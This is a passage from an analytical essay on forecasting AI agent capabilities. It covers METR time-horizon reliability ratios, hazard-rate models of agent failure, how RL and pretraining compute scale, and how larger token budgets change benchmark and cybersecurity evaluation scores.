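Ord considered a ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. That view is harder to maintain with the later models included, because every ratio is below the prediction and the newest model's ratio is less than a quarter of it.

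The downward trend is less certain. The Opus 4.6 figures predate METR's correction of its fitting procedure, and the estimate of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 80% figures also depend partly on the method. METR (2026) notes that its curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. If a new model passes some very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's estimated 80% horizon can fall even if it is no worse at any task. We can be fairly confident that the ratio is below 0.32, but not that agents are becoming less dependable relative to their 50% horizons.

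### What a low ratio can and cannot reveal

Mixing tasks of different difficulty can lower the ratio. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks in a suite and 20 hours on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each half, so the ratio for each half alone is 0.32. Across the whole suite, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 21-minute tasks and 50% on 118-minute tasks, which gives a ratio of 0.18, the same as GPT-5's.

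At 118 minutes, this imaginary agent passes 93% of the easier kind of task and 7% of the harder kind, for an average of 50%. GPT-5's average on tasks of about two hours also combines very different success rates, since it either always or never completes most of them. A low ratio can therefore mean that human time misses much of what makes a task hard for an agent. An agent's record on similar jobs is a better guide than its horizon to whether it will manage a particular two-hour job.

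Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but he later favoured another explanation. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. He now relied on a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, rises over time if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. The estimates of κ for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For people, κ was about 0.37, so people would do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour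 and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern. It is also unclear whether the newest agents still differ from people. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to that of people, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. He was puzzled when the estimate was close to those of other agents. A commenter on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead used the slope of METR's own curve and concluded that Opus 4.5 has basically caught up with people, but called the trend quite noisy.

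The choice of curve matters most when agents must be very reliable. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but in Ord's comparison the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that Ord's second conclusion does not follow from the data. Any logistic curve with a ratio of a quarter or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, as in the example above. It could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises, if they differ enough in difficulty. Among long tasks, the agent succeeds mostly on the easier ones, so the failure rate appears to fall even when it does not fall within any task.

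Repeated runs of the same task provide information that a single curve doesn't. If the failure rate is constant throughout each task, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task four times as to pass a four-hour task of the same kind once. This also holds for a mix of tasks with different failure rates, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The task length at which an agent passes all of four runs half the time should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites a 2026 analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which this length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. On those figures, doubling a task's length comes closer to cubing the chance of success than to squaring it, as a constant failure rate would, so risk grows faster than length.

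Zhao's own estimates mostly agree, but they depend on which tasks are included. On METR's newer suite, the interval excluded a constant failure rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. Even the stronger result could mean either that agents become more likely to fail as they go on or that longer tasks are harder from the start. METR records whether each run succeeded at the end, which is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them requires experiments in which researchers control every step.

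### Adding up numbers for a very long time

Sinha and colleagues built such an experiment around a task so simple that only the number of steps could make it hard. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, a failure could only come from carrying out the steps, which they call execution.

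The seven models tested came from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

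Larger models kept going for considerably longer, even though the task did not require their extra capacity for facts and planning. The gains did not appear to shrink as the models got larger, but four sizes in one model family and three in the other are too few to fit a scaling law. Taking a majority vote among several outputs from a smaller model did not produce the same benefit.

The models also became less accurate as they went on, which breaks the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so the length of the text alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from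 pretraining, because the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Increasing model size solved only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to the history.

Written reasoning made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because RL rewards correct answers over plausible continuations, or because the models' reasoning never referred back to their old answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, which gives the second explanation some support. Asking models to check their own answers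 did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave many words at once and asked for the total, no model managed more than six without reasoning. With it, the researchers looked for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
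| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column shows the success rate per step, calculated from the measured lengths with the pⁿ formula. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in this rate, but their measured lengths differ by a factor of 18.

The models tested are from 2025, and a real agent would add the numbers with a line of code. The experiment shows that reliability alone can limit the length of task a model can complete, and that both larger models and more reasoning raise the limit. It does not show how much of METR's trend comes from execution, since METR's tasks also require planning and knowledge. Sinha and colleagues did find self-conditioning on three more realistic agent tests: household tasks in a text-based world, research questions and online shopping.

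### Why the same step gets harder in a longer task

Even with reasoning, a model can do worse on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of calculations in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. Over 800 runs of each, the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96.

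For Qwen3-8B, most of the difference came from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens to the input, far too few to strain the model's memory in any ordinary sense. The longer lists also led the model to write 1.42 times as much, so the difficulty may have been in finding the right number or keeping track of a longer calculation.

Zhao's result makes the second explanation for the repeated runs worth taking seriously, although it doesn't come from agent tasks and nobody has shown that METR's long tasks have the same effect. A long software task usually involves more code and longer instructions, which could make even its first steps harder than those of a short task. If so, an agent's failures on long tasks would be weak evidence about whether it becomes less reliable as it works.

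### Mistakes that agents repair

The pⁿ formula is too pessimistic because it treats every mistake as a failure of the whole task. The agent in the online shop example broke the invoice page but still finished the job, because a failed test exposed the mistake. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine mistakes in ten therefore has the same effective error rate as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Its 50% length is about 693 steps instead of 69, not counting the extra steps spent on repairs.

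Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, works against this. The effect does not matter if a single mistake ruins the task, but it matters a great deal if the agent could recover, because an unrepaired mistake stays in the context and can lead to others before the agent notices the first. Two agents with the same accuracy on the first step, before the context contains any errors, can therefore perform very differently on a long task, depending on how soon they catch their mistakes.

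METR's researchers read 63 transcripts of failed runs for their original study and saw signs that newer agents were better at correcting their mistakes. GPT-4 often repeated an action that had not worked, whereas a later model was much more likely to try something else. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without being told to. An agent needs some sign that it has made a mistake before it can correct it, and software provides many, such as error messages and failed tests.

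The same dependence limits another remedy, dividing a long task into short ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short chain. But the new task started from the correct result of step 24, which Zhao's program already had. An agent that passes its own unchecked result to the next stage may pass on a mistake, and the next stage can then produce the wrong answer even if it makes no mistakes of its own.

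## What does more training compute buy?

A developer can use more training compute for pretraining, by building a larger model or giving it more text, or for RL, by having the model attempt more tasks. In the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, larger models completed more steps without a mistake, as did models trained with RL to reason. The effect of each use of compute on real agents is harder to measure, because leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use. The best-controlled experiments use much smaller models.

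### Larger models and more text

In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) compared agents built on models of different sizes. Their agents answer difficult research questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. Average accuracy was 20.4% with 1 billion parameters, 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion, a gain of about six percentage points for each doubling in size.

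All three models come from one developer, which used the same general approach and the same tests for each, so differences in tools or scoring are unlikely to explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't hold architecture constant or measure compute. The largest model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. If the 4-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters, the largest model needs about a quarter less compute per training token, so the last 16 points didn't require more compute per token. Size also doesn't reliably predict scores across developers. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 are both many times larger, and they scored 43.0% and 29.6%.

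Continual pretraining, the paper's main subject, means resuming pretraining on a new kind of text before the later stages of training. Su and colleagues made this text from web pages, encyclopedia articles and records of earlier agents' work. A language model turned facts into questions, then wrote plans and first actions for answering them. It also wrote alternatives to each step in the recorded work, so the text showed a choice between several actions and the result of the one taken. Because none of this required running the tools again, they could produce hundreds of billions of tokens.

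As the amount of this text rose from zero to 315 billion tokens, the largest agent's average score rose from 54.2% to 62.2%, counting a question as answered if any of three attempts succeeded. The first 15 billion tokens accounted for 3.8 of those eight points. Training on all 315 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula. Training Grok 4 took tens of thousands of times more.

The team also gave the same model the same later training with and without the extra pretraining. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the extra pretraining added between 4.5 and 14.3 points, depending on which of three data sets the team used for the later training. The version without the extra pretraining got no other text in its place, so the gain could come from more training, more suitable text, or both.

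### Predicting agent scores from compute

A forecaster would like to go straight from a model's FLOP to its score as an agent. An intermediate step can help, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto showed in 2024 that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores, called the first principal component, captured about 80% of the variation between models. This sum can serve as a measure of general capability, much like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used it in a two-step forecast:

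$$G = c \log C + d, \qquad \text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aG + b)}}$$

Here C is pretraining compute and G is general capability. In the first step, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to G. The second step uses an S-curve to convert G into a benchmark score, since a score must stay between 0 and 100%. The four constants come from models that people have already tested.

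Pimpale and colleagues tried several variations, replacing compute with the model's release date in some and taking G from Chatbot Arena in others. On Chatbot Arena, users choose the better of two models' answers, and each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess. They fitted each version to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones on six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

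| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Both two-step versions predicted better from release date than from compute. Among leading models, a later date reflects both more compute and better methods, while the compute figure leaves out the methods. Across all 38 models, including small ones, compute was a better direct predictor than date. Small and large models can come out in the same month, so the date is less informative for this wider group.

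The forecasts for agents didn't use compute, because the developers of most leading models no longer published it. Instead, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict Elo ratings, and Elo ratings to predict agent scores. In February 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffolds and 54% with a simple one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the higher forecast and 27 points above the lower one. The higher forecast was quite good for a prediction made a year ahead, but it tested whether the trend would stay steady, not how compute affects scores.

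The gap between the two forecasts shows that agent scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the team's simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold solved 62% with the same model. A forecast based only on training compute would predict the same score for both. The method's forecasts were much less certain for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Its best estimate was that agents would match the human experts' score in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

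### What RL adds, and where it levels off

Reinforcement learning (RL) began as a small addition to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The paper also reports that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Developers were scaling up RL without a formula to predict the result.

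To find one, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems that a program could check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model solved them. This pass rate, R, followed an S-curve as RL compute C increased:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, so a lower C_mid means faster progress. A higher B makes the middle of the curve steeper. The table shows the effect of A and B for an imaginary model that starts at 20%.

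| RL compute | A = 60%, B = 1 | A = 60%, B = 2 | A = 70%, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 23.6% | 20.4% | 24.5% |
| C_mid | 40.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 × C_mid | 56.4% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| 100 × C_mid | 59.6% | 60.0% | 69.5% |

In the first column, a tenfold increase in training compute from C_mid adds 16 points, and another tenfold increase adds three. By then, the developer gains far more from a higher ceiling than from a steeper curve.

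Several choices changed the ceiling in the experiments. One was the loss function, the formula that turns scored attempts into changes to the parameters. Another was the precision of the arithmetic in the model's last layer. One program generates the model's attempts and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, a penalty for long answers, or a pipeline that left chips idle for less time, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling.

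A larger pretrained model also makes RL more productive. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model in the same experiments overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute. Pretraining and RL are therefore partly complementary, and comparing them only as alternatives misses this.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The prediction was close, but it covered only one doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because the curve levels off only at more compute than most training runs use. A developer still well below the ceiling may therefore be unable to tell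 how high it is. Extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in maths but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do.

### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL needs far more compute than other methods for the same gain. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a maths competition, about 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000 times.

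Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which earlier estimates equate with about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching one step would take about a million times more RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still an efficient use of compute at first, because RL started with so little of it. In the table, pretraining compute is set to 1 and RL compute increases tenfold with each row.

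| RL compute | Total training compute | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 |

xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached the third row. Ord thought that the other leading developers were not far behind, and that cheap gains from RL would end soon after.

The data are the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and that Ord read the slopes off a few points. Better training recipes can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance improved more than twice as fast with the best recipe as with an older standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. The millionfold figure is even less certain, because it is the product of two rough conversions.

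Commenters under *How well does RL scale* also objected that more inference can replace RL only on tasks that a model can already do with enough time, and that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. One doubted that Grok 4 without its RL could match the full model by running 100 times longer. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that users must pay for that reasoning every time they use the model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that this cost did not rise much in 2025 relative to the cost of a person doing the same task.

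Commenters also suggested that the slope may be shallow because answers get longer during training. In DeepSeek's R1 training, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. This alone would halve the slope. Developers could reduce the effect by limiting the length of answers. The commenter who developed the point expected RL's disadvantage to be real but smaller than Ord's estimate.

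### Was the faster trend a one-off?

The fast growth in time horizons since 2024 might be temporary if it came from raising RL's share of compute from 1% to half, since that rise can happen only once. Once RL takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. Suppose RL compute had been growing a hundredfold a year and slowed to fivefold. If each tenfold increase adds the same gain, RL's yearly contribution would fall by about two thirds. Some forecasters therefore expected the doubling time for time horizons to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

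The 2026 data show no return to a seven-month doubling time so far. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 17 hours a year later. The figure reported after the update by Kinniment and colleagues was about a working week (40 hours), with a doubling time of around 3.6 months. Comparing two models on two task suites can't settle the question, because the interval for Opus 4.5 extended to 12 hours, and seven-month doubling from there would also give about 40 hours. The doubling time is better evidence because it draws on more models, and ErnestScribbler found such estimates robust to errors in the human times.

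Anthropic's capability index is also evidence against the one-off account, because it has risen faster since October 2025, when that account would predict a slowdown. But another cause may have taken over as the first faded. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment attributes most of that acceleration to AI doing AI research. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google attributed its own above-trend model to more compute and organisational investment.

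The strong version of the claim, that growth was already back to its old rate by late 2026, looks wrong. Ord's own version is more cautious. In February, he estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027, so his view has yet to be tested.

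Ord also noted that RL mainly improves the skills that developers can check and choose to train, which makes benchmarks less representative than before. METR's November results are consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The continued trend on verifiable tasks is therefore weak evidence about how RL compute affects performance on other tasks.

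### Compute or better methods?

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, the same training compute gives twice the effective compute.

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed fell about 2.8-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute, which combines both trends, would grow about 14-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute would account for about 60% of that growth and better methods for 40%. Across the 5-to-14-month interval, raw compute's share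 ranges from about half to nearly three quarters.

The estimate is a reasonable starting point for pretraining but a poor guide to agents in 2026. It covers models up to 2023 and measures text prediction, so it leaves out RL, scaffolds and training data made for agents. It also applies the same compute saving at every scale, but Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods look better than others in small runs and worse in large ones.

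METR's chart can't show how much of the progress came from compute, methods or data, because all three have improved steadily with time. An explanation based only on compute could fit the same line as one based only on methods. Developers could separate the two effects by training a model with last year's methods on this year's compute, but at full scale they would be paying for a model that few customers would want. Methods also depend on compute, because researchers need it to test which ideas work.

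The most direct recent evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and research done by AI accounts for more than half of the increase, that research accounts for at least a quarter of the company's current progress. That share would count mostly as better methods, although running the AI researchers also takes compute. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain how to read it.

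## What does a larger token budget buy?

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but what it can do as an agent still depends on how many tokens it may use. Serial scaling means raising the token budget of a single attempt. In the online shop example, the invoice page would have stayed broken if the budget had run out at the first failed test. On harder tasks, agents use extra tokens to reason longer, check a result in another way, or abandon an approach and go back to an earlier one.

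### Steep curves and a smooth average

On many agent tests, the average success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, found this pattern on cyber tasks.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) explains this trend by examining individual tasks in two agent evaluations. On a single task, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero until the token budget approaches what the task needs, then climbs steeply and levels off. The table shows how five such curves add up, using invented tasks that each need twice as many tokens as the one before.

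| Token budget | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 2 million | 94% | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 4 million | 100% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 million | 100% | 100% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 70% |
| 16 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 50% | 89% |

Between 2 million and 8 million tokens, the agent goes from almost always failing Task C to almost always completing it. The average score rises more steadily, by 19 or 20 points per doubling, but only because the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty. If all five needed 4 million tokens, the average would rise as steeply as the curve for any single task. With the current tasks, the average would soon level off beyond 16 million tokens because the test has no harder ones. The straight line therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the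 agent, and it doesn't guarantee that the next doubling will add as much.

*EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with five models on 134 tasks. The curves for single tasks varied widely, but their averages were smooth and followed an S-curve on a logarithmic time axis. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a straight line and an S-curve can both fit the same data.

Real tests spread out in this way partly because their tasks differ so much in length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The tokens needed rose roughly as the 0.7th to 1.0th power of human time, so a task twice as long takes 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions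 for a week, which is a millionfold increase from a minute to a week. The fitted powers give an increase of only 230-fold to 2,400-fold from one minute to a 40-hour week. I trust the fitted powers more, though individual tasks vary widely around them.

Jorgensen and colleagues also found that continuing an attempt differs from starting new ones. On a given task, the number of tokens an agent needs varies fairly little between runs. They model an attempt as a random walk, in which the agent moves towards a solution in uneven steps. Lucky and unlucky steps partly cancel, so most successful runs take a similar amount of work. If the agent instead makes independent retries, each with a small chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many tries. On the invented curves above, the same rise takes only three times as many tokens.

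Evaluators who know the shape of the curves can test models with fewer tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues used Bayesian fits, which start from assumptions about the curve and update them with each result. A run that reaches its limit without success still counts as evidence that the task needs more tokens. Fits to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart, while the full evaluation allowed up to 26.75 billion tokens (107 tasks, five runs per task and 50 million tokens per run). But new models also solve tasks that no earlier model could, and these successes are hard to predict, so evaluators still need long runs to find a new model's limits.

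### Seven tests with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All six used the same simple scaffold. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of those ten attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right.

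The table shows how much the average score rose when the token budget increased from the top of its usual range to the study's limit. The last column gives the equivalent gain for a tenfold increase, assuming the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
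| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores changed little, but the token budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but this is measured from a baseline of 1 million tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had mostly levelled off by 16 million tokens, and on HealthBench even 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by about eight points.

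The study also included two cybersecurity evaluations with larger budgets. On a set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular had earlier found that about 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. The second evaluation, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

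*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in performance on such attacks as token budgets grew, in seven models released up to February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and two did plateau. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Larger budgets don't always help, even in cybersecurity. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on the hacking benchmark Cybench.

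Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues used six of the seven tests to examine why. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six, where a task counted as solved if at least two of the five runs succeeded. They solved those tasks more consistently on five of the tests and with fewer tokens on four. A small budget can hide much of this progress, because it cuts off attempts at the hardest tasks first.

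On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is a sevenfold increase for 20 times the tokens, or about 57% for each doubling of the budget. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A horizon doubling time measured at one budget therefore may not hold at another, which matters for safety rules that rely on such tests.

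### Where long attempts stall

Most failed attempts in McFadyen and colleagues' study ended well before using up their token budget. To save compute, the scaffold stopped an agent that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended 31% of the runs with feedback, even though the agent had learned each time that its answer was wrong. Only 0.3% used up their budget. On TerminalBench, about two in five failed runs with feedback used up the budget, so more tokens might have helped some of them succeed.

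Feedback helped most where an agent could use it to keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user without an answer key, because the study counted a run as solved if any submission was correct, while the user would have to work out which one to trust. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

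Failed attempts also use a lot of tokens. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a test of 27 models on 191 tasks, failed runs typically took about twice as many rounds as successful ones. Token use grew roughly as the 1.67th power of the number of rounds, probably because agents reread a growing context. At that rate, doubling the number of rounds more than triples token use.

Irregular therefore proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless approach. A business would want a budget near the lowest point, but a safety tester measuring the most a model can do may need a much larger one.

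It is hard to tell early on which attempts should get more tokens. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models look at the first fifth of several research agents' runs on each task and predict the typical final score. The models did no better than a simple statistical method. They were better at ranking tasks by how much improvement remained, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Progress came in jumps separated by long flat stretches, so a lack of recent progress is a poor reason to stop a run.

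More tokens can also help an agent make progress on a task without completing it. On the office and computer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the available partial credit with about 37,000 tokens, while Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.2% with about 225,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tokens because the models differ, but it suggests that agents can make partial progress with relatively few tokens. Finishing was much harder, and none of the compared models completed more than 10% of the tasks longer than about two and a quarter hours.

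### Written and unwritten reasoning

Some of an agent's tokens are actions and some are reasoning that the model writes before it acts. In the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, written reasoning let models complete far more steps in one turn. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but writing lets it store an intermediate result and continue from there.

A larger token budget usually helps less when an agent already reasons a fair amount. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-6 Astra in 200 robot-control trials at medium reasoning effort and 200 at high. The success rate rose from 62.5% to 69%, though chance could account for some of the difference.

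The last steps in a chain of reasoning may have little effect on the final answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each written step influenced the answer on short maths and logic problems. On six-step school maths problems, this influence had mostly disappeared by the fifth step. On a logic test, later steps even interfered with an answer that one model had already worked out. An agent's reasoning about new information, such as test output, may well behave differently.

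Models can also do some reasoning without writing it down. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. More pretraining may therefore let a model do internally some of the reasoning it would otherwise use tokens to write out.

### The cost of an hour's work

A budget of 50 million tokens sounds extravagant, but AISI's runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. For comparison, a software engineer in METR's data costs about $120 an hour. The fair comparison has to include failures. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the user can recognise a success and try again independently, the expected cost is

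$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

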